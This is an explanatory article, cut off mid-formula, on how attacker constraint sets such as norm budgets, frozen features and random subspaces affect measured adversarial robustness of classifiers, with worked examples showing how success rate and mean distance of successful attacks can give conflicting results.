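# How attacker constraint sets affect measured adversarial robustness

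## What are attacker constraint sets and robustness metrics?

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a record of network traffic, one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving the right labels when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An attacker with no limits can always get a different label, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so researchers permit only certain changes, which form the attacker's constraint set. They then summarize the results of the attack in a number, called a robustness metric, and use it to compare models.

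Stricter limits on the attacker can cause two standard metrics, attack success rate and the average size of a successful change, to give conflicting results. If the attacker can make only smaller changes, the attack succeeds on fewer inputs, so the model looks more robust. But the remaining successes are the ones that needed little change, so their average size also drops, which makes the model look less robust by that metric.

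### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An input x is a list of n numbers. For an image, these are usually pixel intensities between 0 and 1. The classifier gives every label a score, and C(x) is the label with the highest score. A perturbation δ is the change an attacker makes to x, so the classifier receives x + δ. If δ is allowed and C(x + δ) is the wrong label, x + δ is an adversarial example.

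*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of a "wrong" prediction on x + δ: it differs from the prediction on x, from the true label of x + δ, or from the true label of x. According to the paper, the three nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and small perturbations. They differ on inputs that the classifier mislabels before any attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes in a footnote that papers differ on whether to count such inputs at all. This choice changes the denominators of the metrics below.

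The size of a perturbation depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and explain the versions in common use. Take δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

- L0 is the number of coordinates that change, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it where it was.)
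- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.7.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, here 0.4.

Spreading the same total evenly, as (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), keeps L1 at 0.7 but lowers L2 to 0.35 and L∞ to 0.175, and raises L0 to 4. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on the norm used to measure it.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets ε to 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in L∞. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The paper takes these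 thresholds from earlier researchers, who chose them so that no allowed change should alter the true label.

### What goes into a constraint set

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each data point a set S of allowed perturbations and evaluate the model by the worst that can happen inside it,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

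where y is the true label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The notation S(x) is a little more careful, because the set usually depends on the input: a pixel already at full brightness cannot get brighter. The constraint set covers only what the attacker can do. What the attacker wants, and how much the attacker knows about the model, are separate parts of what Carlini and colleagues call the threat model.

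A norm budget is the most familiar ingredient of S(x), and a valid range for each feature nearly always comes with it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, add a cap on each coordinate and write the whole set out:

$$S(B,c;x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le B,\ \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\ \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n\}$$

Here B limits the total change and c limits the change to any one colour value. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, since the valid range already stops a value from moving by more than 1. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses a similar set, in which each coordinate has its own cap E_i and the average absolute change is at most 4/255. Setting E_i to zero would stop the attacker from changing coordinate i, which is the simplest way to limit which features an attacker may change.

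Outside images, frozen features are the normal case, and so are rules that link one feature to another. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, worked through a set of loan applications and found 94 bounds on feature values, 19 features that the attacker cannot change, and 10 relations between features. One relation ties the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

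$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% monthly interest, the instalment I is 332.14. An attacker who lowers the loan to 9,000 must also lower the instalment to 298.93, or the application will be inconsistent. Rules like this one restrict the perturbed inputs to a curved surface through x instead of a full ball around it.

### Tightening a set and changing it

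Two constraint sets are nested when one lies inside the other. Lowering c in the set of Shirian and colleagues while keeping B fixed produces nested sets, and so does lowering ε in any fixed norm. Moving from the larger set to the smaller one is called tightening. Tightening only removes options from the attacker, so the exact worst-case risk cannot rise, although an attack program that searches imperfectly may record a higher success rate.

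Constraint sets defined by different norms usually do not contain one another. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, and each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but the L2 size of that perturbation is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget. A model's result under one budget therefore gives no general upper or lower bound on its result under the other.

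Some constraint sets are not defined by a norm. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) points out that a human observer may miss a local edit to a few pixels, a slight shift of the whole image or a slight rotation, and that no single metric describes all of these exactly. A one-pixel shift can be very large in L2. Replacing a norm ball with a set of small shifts therefore changes the attacker, and it would be a mistake to call the new test "stricter" or "looser".

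### Boundary distance and constrained distance

The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. How far an input lies from it depends on which routes are open, so two distances are necessary:

$$d(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) \ne C(x)\}$$

$$d_S(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \delta \in S(x),\ C(x+\delta) \ne C(x)\}$$

The boundary distance d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the label. The constrained distance d_S(x) is the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that changes the label, or infinity if no allowed perturbation does. Both distances are measured in a norm, and comparisons are meaningful only if they use the same one.

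Suppose an input has two features, both at 0, and a classifier's label changes when 3x₁ + 4x₂ reaches 2.5. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is δ = (0.3, 0.4), so the boundary distance is 0.5. If the attacker may change only x₂, the constrained distance is 2.5/4 = 0.625. If only x₁ may change, it is 2.5/3, about 0.83. With a budget of 0.7 in that last case, no allowed perturbation changes the label, so the constrained distance is infinite. *BlackboxBench* (2023) illustrates the same effect in three dimensions, where an attacker confined to a plane has farther to go than one who can leave the plane.

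By definition, d_S(x) is at least as large as d(x). If one constraint set contains another, the constrained distance for the smaller set is at least as large as for the larger set. If neither contains the other, either distance can be larger. If the only constraint is a budget, so that S(x) is a ball of radius ε in the same norm used to measure distance, d_S(x) equals d(x) for every input with an adversarial example in that ball and is infinite for every other input.

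Papers sometimes report this quantity in a different form. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) defines an "attackability score" as the reciprocal of the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation, so a high score means the input is close to the boundary.

### Three basic metrics

The metrics described so far apply to a single input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) separates such local metrics from global ones, which summarise the model as a whole. The discussion below mainly uses three global metrics, which differ in which inputs they count.

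The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the label. A model with a lower rate appears more robust. Researchers disagree about which inputs to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses only images that the model originally classified correctly, as do Shirian and colleagues, whereas *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) divides by all samples. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network for loan decisions with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly steps towards higher loss and then returns to the norm ball. The attack changed the label in 22.20% of cases, but none of the altered applications obeyed the domain rules, so the success rate under the real constraint set was 0%.

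Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and a higher value suggests a more robust model. Inputs that the model got wrong before the attack count as errors. Croce and colleagues define exact robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in the constraint set. Computing this is NP-hard for norm balls even with single-layer networks, so researchers instead run an attack, which gives an upper bound because it may miss perturbations that cause errors.

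The mean distance of successes is the average perturbation size over successfully attacked inputs only. A higher value makes a model look more robust, because the attacker needed larger perturbations to succeed.

Suppose a model correctly labels eight of the ten inputs in a test set. An attack succeeds on six of those eight, with perturbations of size 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Metric | Denominator | Value | Looks more robust when |
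|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | the 8 inputs attacked | 6/8 = 75% | lower |
| Robust accuracy | all 10 test inputs | 2/10 = 20% | higher |
| Mean distance of successes | the 6 successes | 1.2/6 = 0.2 | higher |

In this example, one minus the success rate is 25%, but robust accuracy is 20%. The two differ because the attack covers only correctly classified inputs, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate, or 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric of that name, sets adversarial accuracy equal to one minus the success rate, which is true only when both use the same denominator.

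The mean distance of successes includes only inputs on which the attack succeeded, so changing the constraint set changes which inputs enter the average. Shirian and colleagues met this problem when they compared how visible the changes made to images by different attacks were, and they repeated the comparison on images for which the attack had succeeded under both conditions.

Carlini and colleagues give two standard definitions of robustness: the worst-case loss within a budget, and the average or median minimum distance over the whole data distribution. A median over *all* inputs includes those where the attack failed. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports model accuracy for its L∞ attacks and median distance for its L2 attacks. Its median curves are missing wherever an attack succeeded on fewer than half the inputs. This is correct because the middle input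 then has no known adversarial example, and so no finite distance to report.

### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

The pairing of "how often" with "how far" has a formal version in Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They begin with the pointwise robustness ρ(f, x) of a classifier f at x, the smallest ε at which some perturbation of L∞ size at most ε changes the label (strictly, the infimum). This is the boundary distance in L∞. From it they build two statistics:

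$$\phi(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr[\rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \mu(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(f,x) \mid \rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon]$$

Adversarial frequency φ is the fraction of all inputs on which a perfect attacker succeeds. Adversarial severity μ is the mean distance of those successes when the attacker always uses the smallest perturbation that works. Bastani and colleagues could not use the signed-gradient attack to estimate severity because every adversarial example it finds has size exactly ε, even when a smaller perturbation would work.

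The word "severity" is easy to misread. A smaller μ means worse severity, because the nearest adversarial examples are closer. When Bastani and colleagues write that a network has "low adversarial severity", they mean that its μ is large, near ε. From here on, "mean distance of successes" replaces "severity" to avoid this confusion.

In Bastani and colleagues' own experiments, the two statistics disagree about which of two networks is more robust. They fine-tuned one copy of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on adversarial examples from an older attack, and another copy on examples from their own algorithm. After two rounds, they measured both copies with the older attack at a budget of 20 on the 0–255 scale. The first copy had a frequency of 0.99% and a mean distance of successes of 10.9, while the second had 1.12% and 12.2. The first copy therefore fails slightly less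 often, but its failures lie closer to the original images. These differences are weak evidence, because with 10,000 test images each copy has only about a hundred failures. They treat frequency as more important in most cases and use distance to separate networks with similar frequencies. They also plot the number of vulnerable inputs against ε, an early robustness curve. The two copies' curves cross, with the second copy more robust at small budgets and the first slightly more robust as the budget approaches 20.

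## Why does a smaller budget lower both the success rate and the average distance of successful attacks?

Bastani and colleagues compared two networks at one budget. Success rate and mean distance of successful attacks can also give conflicting indications of a single network's robustness when only the budget is lowered. Inputs that need larger perturbations no longer count as successes, so both measures can fall. The lower success rate suggests the network is more robust, while the lower mean distance suggests it is less robust.

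### What tightening cannot do

Suppose S₁(x) lies inside S₂(x) for every input x, and the attacker is perfect, meaning it finds a label-changing perturbation whenever the constraint set contains one. Any label-changing perturbation in S₁(x) is also in S₂(x), so the constrained distance cannot be smaller under S₁.

Now let A₁ and A₂ be the inputs on which the attacker succeeds under S₁ and under S₂. If x is in A₁, the perturbation that changed its label is still available under S₂, so x is in A₂ as well. With the same N inputs attacked both times,

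$$A_1 \subseteq A_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{|A_1|}{N} \le \frac{|A_2|}{N}$$

and the success rate cannot rise when the set shrinks. Robust accuracy cannot fall, for much the same reason: if the classifier labels x correctly under every perturbation in S₂(x), it does so under every perturbation in the smaller S₁(x).

The argument uses no norm, so it covers frozen features and domain rules as well as budgets. It does need the perfect attacker.

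Measured success rates usually fall as the budget shrinks. In *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018) attacked thirteen image classifiers with two gradient attacks at four budgets each. The error rate rose with every increase in the budget for all 26 pairs of classifier and attack. For ResNet-152, a large ImageNet classifier, the signed-gradient attack gave an error rate of 59.61% at a budget of 0.3/256 and 79.21% at 0.75/256. Although these attacks are far from perfect, they fix a direction and then lengthen the step up to the allowed maximum, so any example they find at a small budget remains available at a larger one.

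None of this applies to an average over successes only, because the proof compares each input with itself, whereas the mean distance of successes is averaged over A₁ in one test and A₂ in the other.

### Ten inputs at two budgets

In this example, a model correctly classifies ten inputs whose distances to the decision boundary are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The attacker always finds the smallest perturbation that works.

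| Budget | Distances of the successes | Success rate | Robust accuracy | Mean distance of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | all ten | 100% | 0% | 6.8 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 70% | 30% | 31/7 ≈ 4.43 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 60% | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Cutting the budget from 8 to 4 puts the three inputs with boundary distances of 6, 7 and 8 out of reach. This lowers the success rate from 70% to 40%. It also lowers the mean distance of successful attacks from 4.43 to 2.5, because the average no longer includes those three inputs. The model and every boundary distance are the same in both rows, so robustness has not changed, even though the lower success rate looks like a gain and the lower mean distance looks like a loss.

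The three inputs that drop out have a mean distance of 7, and the four that stay have a mean of 2.5. The mean at budget 8 is the weighted average of the two groups, (4 × 2.5 + 3 × 7)/7 = 4.43. A lower budget always removes the inputs farthest from the boundary, so the average falls even though no input's own distance has changed.

Using a median of the successes doesn't help. It is 4 at budget 8 and 2.5 at budget 4.

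### The general rule

Let F(ε) be the share of inputs whose boundary distance is at most ε, and let f be its density. For a perfect attacker F(ε) is the success rate at budget ε. The mean distance of successes is

$$m(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[d \mid d \le \varepsilon] = \frac{1}{F(\varepsilon)}\int_0^{\varepsilon} t\,f(t)\,dt$$

Differentiating the quotient gives two terms, one from the integral and one from the denominator:

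$$m'(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon f(\varepsilon)}{F(\varepsilon)} - \frac{f(\varepsilon)}{F(\varepsilon)^2}\int_0^{\varepsilon} t\,f(t)\,dt$$

The last integral equals F(ε)m(ε), so

$$m'(\varepsilon) = \frac{f(\varepsilon)\,\big(\varepsilon - m(\varepsilon)\big)}{F(\varepsilon)}$$

The ratio f/F is the rate at which new successes appear as the budget grows, relative to existing successes. The difference ε − m is how much farther out a new success lies than the average existing one. No success lies beyond ε, so m(ε) is at most ε and the derivative is never negative. The derivative is zero where no inputs lie at distance ε. In the ten-input example, budgets of 4 and 5 give the same mean because no boundary distance falls between them.

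So the fall in both metrics isn't an accident of the ten numbers. For any model and any data, a smaller budget lowers the mean distance of successes or leaves it where it was, provided that the budget and the distances use the same norm. (Limits on the *kind* of change are another matter, because they can lengthen the distances of the inputs that remain.)

Suppose the distances from inputs to the boundary are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum D. For a budget ε up to D, the success rate is ε/D and the mean distance of successful attacks is ε/2, so halving the budget halves both. The mean here depends only on the budget, not on D. For example, if distances run evenly from 0 to 10 for one model, and every input is twice as far from the boundary for a second model, the second model's distances run from 0 to 20. At a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on 80% of inputs for the first model and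 40% for the second, but the mean distance of successes is 4 for both.

### The conditional average in published work

Many papers on attacks call this average distortion. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports it in L2 next to the success rate and calls it the conditional average distortion. The paper conditions on success because "distortion makes no sense for a failure".

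Their results include a case where the average distance of successful attacks is misleading. They attacked a small classifier of handwritten digits before and after adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step signed-gradient attack, fell from 89% to 15%. The mean distortion of its successful attacks also fell, from 5.02 to 4.53, which wrongly suggests that adversarial examples had become easier to reach. On the same two networks, an L2 version of projected gradient descent succeeded on every image, so its average left out no failures. Its mean distortion rose from 1.71 to 2.52, which shows that the defence made the attacker go farther.

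A defence changes the distances themselves, so the derivative above doesn't determine whether the average will rise or fall. In the same experiments, adversarial training of an ImageNet classifier cut FGSM's success rate from 97% to 6%, while the mean distortion rose from 5.92 to 6.40.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), the same group's next attack paper, has a cleaner comparison. It uses the same conditional average and compares runs of 20 and 100 steps for each attack. One of the attacks, decoupling direction and norm (DDN), lengthens the perturbation while the network's predicted label is still correct and shortens it once the label has changed. The table gives DDN's results on digits for an undefended network and for one trained on FGSM examples.

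| DDN attack | Success rate, undefended | Success rate, defended | Mean distortion, undefended | Mean distortion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 51% | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 100 steps | 100% | 100% | 1.41 | 1.60 |

After 20 steps, the defended network looks better by success rate but worse by mean distortion. After 100 steps, the attack succeeds on every image, and the defended network has the higher mean distortion. Too few steps can act like a budget on perturbation size, because the steps run out before the attack reaches the decision boundary on images that are far from it.

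We can roughly check that explanation from the figures if we assume that the longer run never ends with a larger perturbation on the same image. For the defended network, the 51% of images that were successfully attacked within 20 steps then have a mean distance of at most 1.28 in the longer run. To bring the overall mean to 1.60, the other 49% must average at least (1.60 − 0.51 × 1.28)/0.49, or about 1.93, so the images missing from the short run were, on average, the more distant ones.

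### Attacks that spend the whole budget

So far the attacker has used the smallest perturbation that works, but some attacks don't try to minimize the perturbation. The signed-gradient attack, for example, always uses a perturbation of size ε, unless the valid input range forces a smaller one. Agarwal and colleagues repeat Bastani and colleagues' objection to using the mean distance of successes with this attack.

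In the formula, m(ε) = ε for every model, so the mean is the budget that the experimenter chose. A network that fails on 90% of inputs has the same mean as one that fails on 10%, and halving the budget halves the mean for both.

The mean distance of successful attacks can also make a network look much more robust than it is. When Bastani and colleagues ran the signed-gradient attack on LeNet with a step of 20, it found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images. The mean distance would have been 20, the highest possible at that budget, based on that one image. Their own algorithm, which looked for the smallest perturbation, found adversarial examples within 20 for 7.15% of the test images, at a mean distance of 12.4.

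Zhang and colleagues found much the same thing across attacks in their smoothing paper. In one test, the attacker built examples on an ImageNet classifier and used them against a copy that blurs its inputs first. The attacker could not try several perturbation sizes. Four of the six attacks had mean distortions between 5.12 and 5.14, but their success rates ranged from 77% to 100%.

Researchers usually fix this by running the attack at many perturbation sizes and recording the smallest one that works on each image. Zhang and colleagues do this in their other tests. The result is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because another direction might reach it sooner, but it can at least differ between models.

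### When inputs drop out at the near end

A lower budget removes distant inputs from the average. The average can also lose nearby inputs, because most studies attack only the inputs that the model labels correctly. Suppose the model in the ten-input example gets worse and mislabels the inputs at distances 1 and 2 before any attack. At budget 8, the successful attacks now have distances 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, so their mean rises from 4.43 to 5.6. The success rate falls from 70% to 62.5% (5 of 8). Both figures improve even though the only change is two new mistakes. Robust accuracy stays at 30% because it counts all ten inputs.

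Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility about their own results in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as deer from dogs, and in some runs added fresh random noise to every image during training. In one series, they drew the noise for each colour value uniformly between −a and a. At a = 1, the noise can be as large as the full range of colour values. They tested the networks on images without added noise. Their attack moves each correctly labelled image along the gradient of the loss, tries 256 step lengths up to an L2 size of 5, and records the smallest one that changes the network's label.

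They report nine pairs of classes for the noise experiments. Averaged over the nine test sets, the results are:

| Training noise a | Accuracy | Success rate | Mean distance of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Sutton and colleagues observe that the average attack size seems to grow with the training noise. They suggest, but do not test, that the drop in accuracy could cause this by removing images from the average: a less accurate network is most likely to mislabel the images nearest the original boundary, which needed the smallest attacks.

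The growth is less regular than that description implies. A little noise nearly halves the mean, and only the strongest noise raises it above its value for networks trained without noise. The success rate at a = 1 is nearly identical to the rate without noise.

Their figures also limit how much of the increase in mean distance the drop-outs can explain. For deer against dogs, the network without noise labels 90.60% of test images correctly, and the attack succeeds on 98.34% of those, or 89.1% of all test images, at a mean distance of 0.67. With a = 1, accuracy falls 9.3 points to 81.30%. The drop-outs would raise the mean most if every lost image had been an attack success at distance zero. Removing them would then leave the total distance unchanged and reduce the successes from 89.1% to 79.8% of test images, so the mean would rise to 0.67 × 89.1/79.8, or about 0.75, compared with the measured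 mean of 1.26.

The same sum for the other pairs gives a mixed answer. The mean is higher at a = 1 than without noise in six of the nine. In four of these (bird and cat, cat and deer, deer and dog, frog and horse) the rise is larger than drop-outs could produce even in the extreme case. For dog and frog, and for ship and truck, they could account for all of it. Ships and trucks show how large the effect might be: accuracy falls from 95.80% to 74.60%, which could lift the mean from 1.13 to as much as 1.58 with no change in any remaining image, and the measured value is 1.41. (These ceilings use the net loss of accuracy. Some images may have gone from wrong to right, so they are approximate.)

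Selection may therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The boundary may also have moved away from many images, or the gradient may have become a worse guide to the nearest crossing, which would lengthen the measured distances without changing the true ones. The spread of the results fits the gradient explanation slightly better, though this is only a hint. For deer and dogs, the standard deviation grew from 0.53 to 1.47, more than the mean did, so a minority of very long attacks is pulling the average up.

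### The case for averaging over successes

Distance is useful alongside the success rate because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, accuracy under attack gives very little information about how much perturbation an attack needs. Two networks can both fail on half their inputs at ε = 8 even if almost all of one network's failures occur at distances below 1.

Bastani and colleagues justify conditioning by how they choose ε. Perturbations smaller than ε should not change the label, because a person would not change it either. They argue that if an input has no adversarial example within ε, the exact distance to the nearest one does not matter. If the threshold is 20, a network shouldn't score higher because an input's nearest adversarial example is at distance 200.

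That justifies treating all distances beyond ε alike, but not leaving those inputs out of the average. In the earlier example of ten inputs at budget 8, a defence might move the inputs at distances 6, 7 and 8 out to 9, 10 and 11 and leave the others unchanged. Three more inputs would be safe and none would be closer to the boundary, but the mean distance of successful attacks would fall from 4.43 to 2.5. If the defence also moved the inputs at 1, 2, 3 and 4 outward by 0.1 each, the mean would still be only 2.6. Because this mean can fall even when every vulnerable input has moved farther from the boundary, it cannot measure robustness by itself.

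Something like this may have happened in Bastani and colleagues' own experiment. They fine-tuned a copy of LeNet on examples from their own algorithm and also used that algorithm to measure the result. The share of vulnerable test images fell from 7.15% before fine-tuning to 5.40% after one round and 5.03% after two. The mean distance fell from 12.4 to 12.2 and then 11.7, which they read as a slight worsening. If the remaining vulnerable images were among the original ones and had kept their distances, the images that became safe would have had a mean distance of about 14. Fine-tuning would then have protected mostly images that were already harder to attack. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't show how individual images changed.

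Reason can be found, though, for the narrower use that Bastani and colleagues recommend, which is to separate networks with similar success rates. Integrating the formula for m(ε) by parts gives

$$m(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \frac{1}{F(\varepsilon)}\int_0^{\varepsilon} F(t)\,dt$$

The integral adds up the success rates at all smaller budgets. If two networks have the same F(ε), the one with the larger m(ε) has the smaller integral, so the attack succeeds on fewer of its inputs on average over budgets from 0 to ε. In that case, a larger mean distance indicates a more robust network. When the attack succeeds on every input, as in the 100-step runs of Zhang and colleagues, F(ε) is the same for both networks and the mean covers all the inputs attacked.

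When success rates differ, rearranging the identity gives the average success rate over all budgets up to ε as F(ε)(1 − m(ε)/ε), which uses both statistics. Bastani and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network, which reduced the share of vulnerable images from 61.5% to 59.6% and raised their mean distance from 2.82 to 3.88. Consistent with both changes, the average success rate over budgets from 0 to 20 fell from 52.8% to 48.0%. For LeNet, the success rate and the mean distance both fell, and the average success rate dropped from 2.7% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning therefore made LeNet harder to attack over the range as a whole, even though the mean distance of successful attacks decreased.

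## How does limiting the kind of change alter the distance to the decision boundary?

Reducing the attacker's budget does not change an input's distance to the decision boundary, but most other limits do. An attacker who may change only some features, or move only in some directions, usually has to take a longer route to the boundary. Some inputs can then no longer be attacked successfully, which tends to lower the mean distance of successful attacks, but the attacks that still succeed are longer, which tends to raise it. Which effect is larger depends on how evenly the constraint increases the distances, and in a linear classifier it increases them all by the same factor.

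### Frozen features in a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two labels computes w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature, and picks the label by the sign of the result. To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ has to cancel that number, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

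Some δ always attains the limit, so the boundary distance in Lp is

$$d(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

Mathematicians call the q-norm the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are duals of each other.

Now suppose the attacker may change only the features in a set J. The other entries of δ are zero, so their weights no longer help, and the distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w_J‖_q, where w_J keeps only the weights of the features in J. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove this formula. The numerator is the same as before, so every distance has grown by the factor

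$$r = \frac{\|w\|_q}{\|w_J\|_q}$$

which does not depend on x. An input close to the boundary and an input far from it both end up r times as far away.

The earlier example with the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.5 and an input at the origin shows how r depends on the norm:

| Norm | Both features | Only x₂ | Only x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.625 | 0.625 (r = 1) | 0.833 (r = 1.33) |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.625 (r = 1.25) | 0.833 (r = 1.67) |
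| L∞ | 0.357 | 0.625 (r = 1.75) | 0.833 (r = 2.33) |

Freezing x₁ doesn't change the L1 distance to the decision boundary, because the smallest L1 attack changes only x₂, the feature with the largest weight. The smallest L∞ attack changes every feature, so each frozen feature increases the L∞ distance.

If the k open features are chosen at random from n, the expected average of |w_i|^q over them equals the average over all features. So ‖w_J‖_q is roughly (k/n)^{1/q}‖w‖_q, and r is roughly (n/k)^{1/q}. With 300 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values open, r is about 10.2 in L∞ and 3.2 in L2. For L1 the exponent is zero, so the formula gives r = 1. This is slightly too low, because the true r is the largest weight divided by the largest open weight, which would be about 1.2 if the weights followed a normal distribution.

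The analysis above does not account for the valid range of each feature. If a pixel can't change by the required amount without leaving that range, the attacker must change other pixels more, so r varies from image to image.

### Random directions

A constraint can limit an attacker to certain combinations of features, rather than to certain individual features. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an attacker who may use any combination of k randomly drawn directions, which together span a k-dimensional subspace. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation within that subspace that changes the classifier's output, so the setting lies between random noise (k = 1) and an unrestricted attack (k = n, the input dimension).

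For a linear classifier, the attacker can use only the part of the weight vector w that lies in the subspace they are limited to. A random k-dimensional subspace captures about k/n of the squared length of a fixed vector, so the usable part of w has length about √(k/n)‖w‖₂, and the L2 distance to the boundary grows by a factor of about √(n/k). With n = 3,072 and k = 300, this factor is 3.2, which increases a distance of 0.25 to 0.8. For ten labels and these dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the constrained distance for a single random subspace is between 0.69 and 0.96 with probability above 97%.

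Because of the square root, the distance grows slowly. Leaving the attacker 1% of the dimensions multiplies it by only ten, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that the resulting change may still be too small for a person to see. If the attacker is limited to a single random direction, the factor is typically around √3,072, or 55. The distance of 0.25 then becomes 13.9, which amounts to changing each colour value by a quarter of its full range. So a classifier can label noisy images correctly even when it has adversarial examples very close by.

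Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image networks, using 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. They divided the measured growth in distance by √(n/k), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. When the subspace had a quarter of the full number of dimensions, the values were between 1.00 and 1.01. When it had a hundredth, they were between 1.04 and 1.10, so distances grew by a factor of 10.4 to 11.0 instead of the predicted 10.

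Limiting changes to a random subspace comes close to multiplying all distances by one number only when the subspace has many dimensions. On handwritten digits, a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight, so the distance depends heavily on which subspace is drawn, and the standard deviation around the average was 0.34. On the two ImageNet networks, a hundredth is about 1,500 dimensions, and the standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.08.

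They also tried a subspace that was not random in this sense, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized. It had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. The attack still changed the label, and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

### When the boundary bends

The square-root rule carries over to neural networks, which aren't linear, only if the decision boundary is nearly flat. An attacker who can't take the shortest route to the boundary has to travel farther sideways, and the boundary can curve more over that distance.

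Suppose an input is at distance 1 from the decision boundary and the attacker can move it in only one direction, 60° off the shortest route. If the boundary is a straight line, the constrained distance is 2. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 around the region with the other label, it curves away from the input, so the attacker misses it and the constrained distance is infinite. If the circle instead surrounds the region with the input's own label, the boundary curves towards the attacker's path and the constrained distance is 1.61.

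The same bend changes the factor less for an input that starts closer to the boundary. At distance 0.2, the factor is 2.14 when the boundary bends away from the path and 1.89 when it bends towards it, compared with 2 when it is straight. So curvature not only shifts r but also gives near and far inputs different factors.

Fawzi and colleagues define curvature through the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. The smaller the ball at the worst point, the greater the curvature κ, which is one over the ball's radius. Their theorem for nonlinear classifiers requires

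$$\kappa\, d(x) \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

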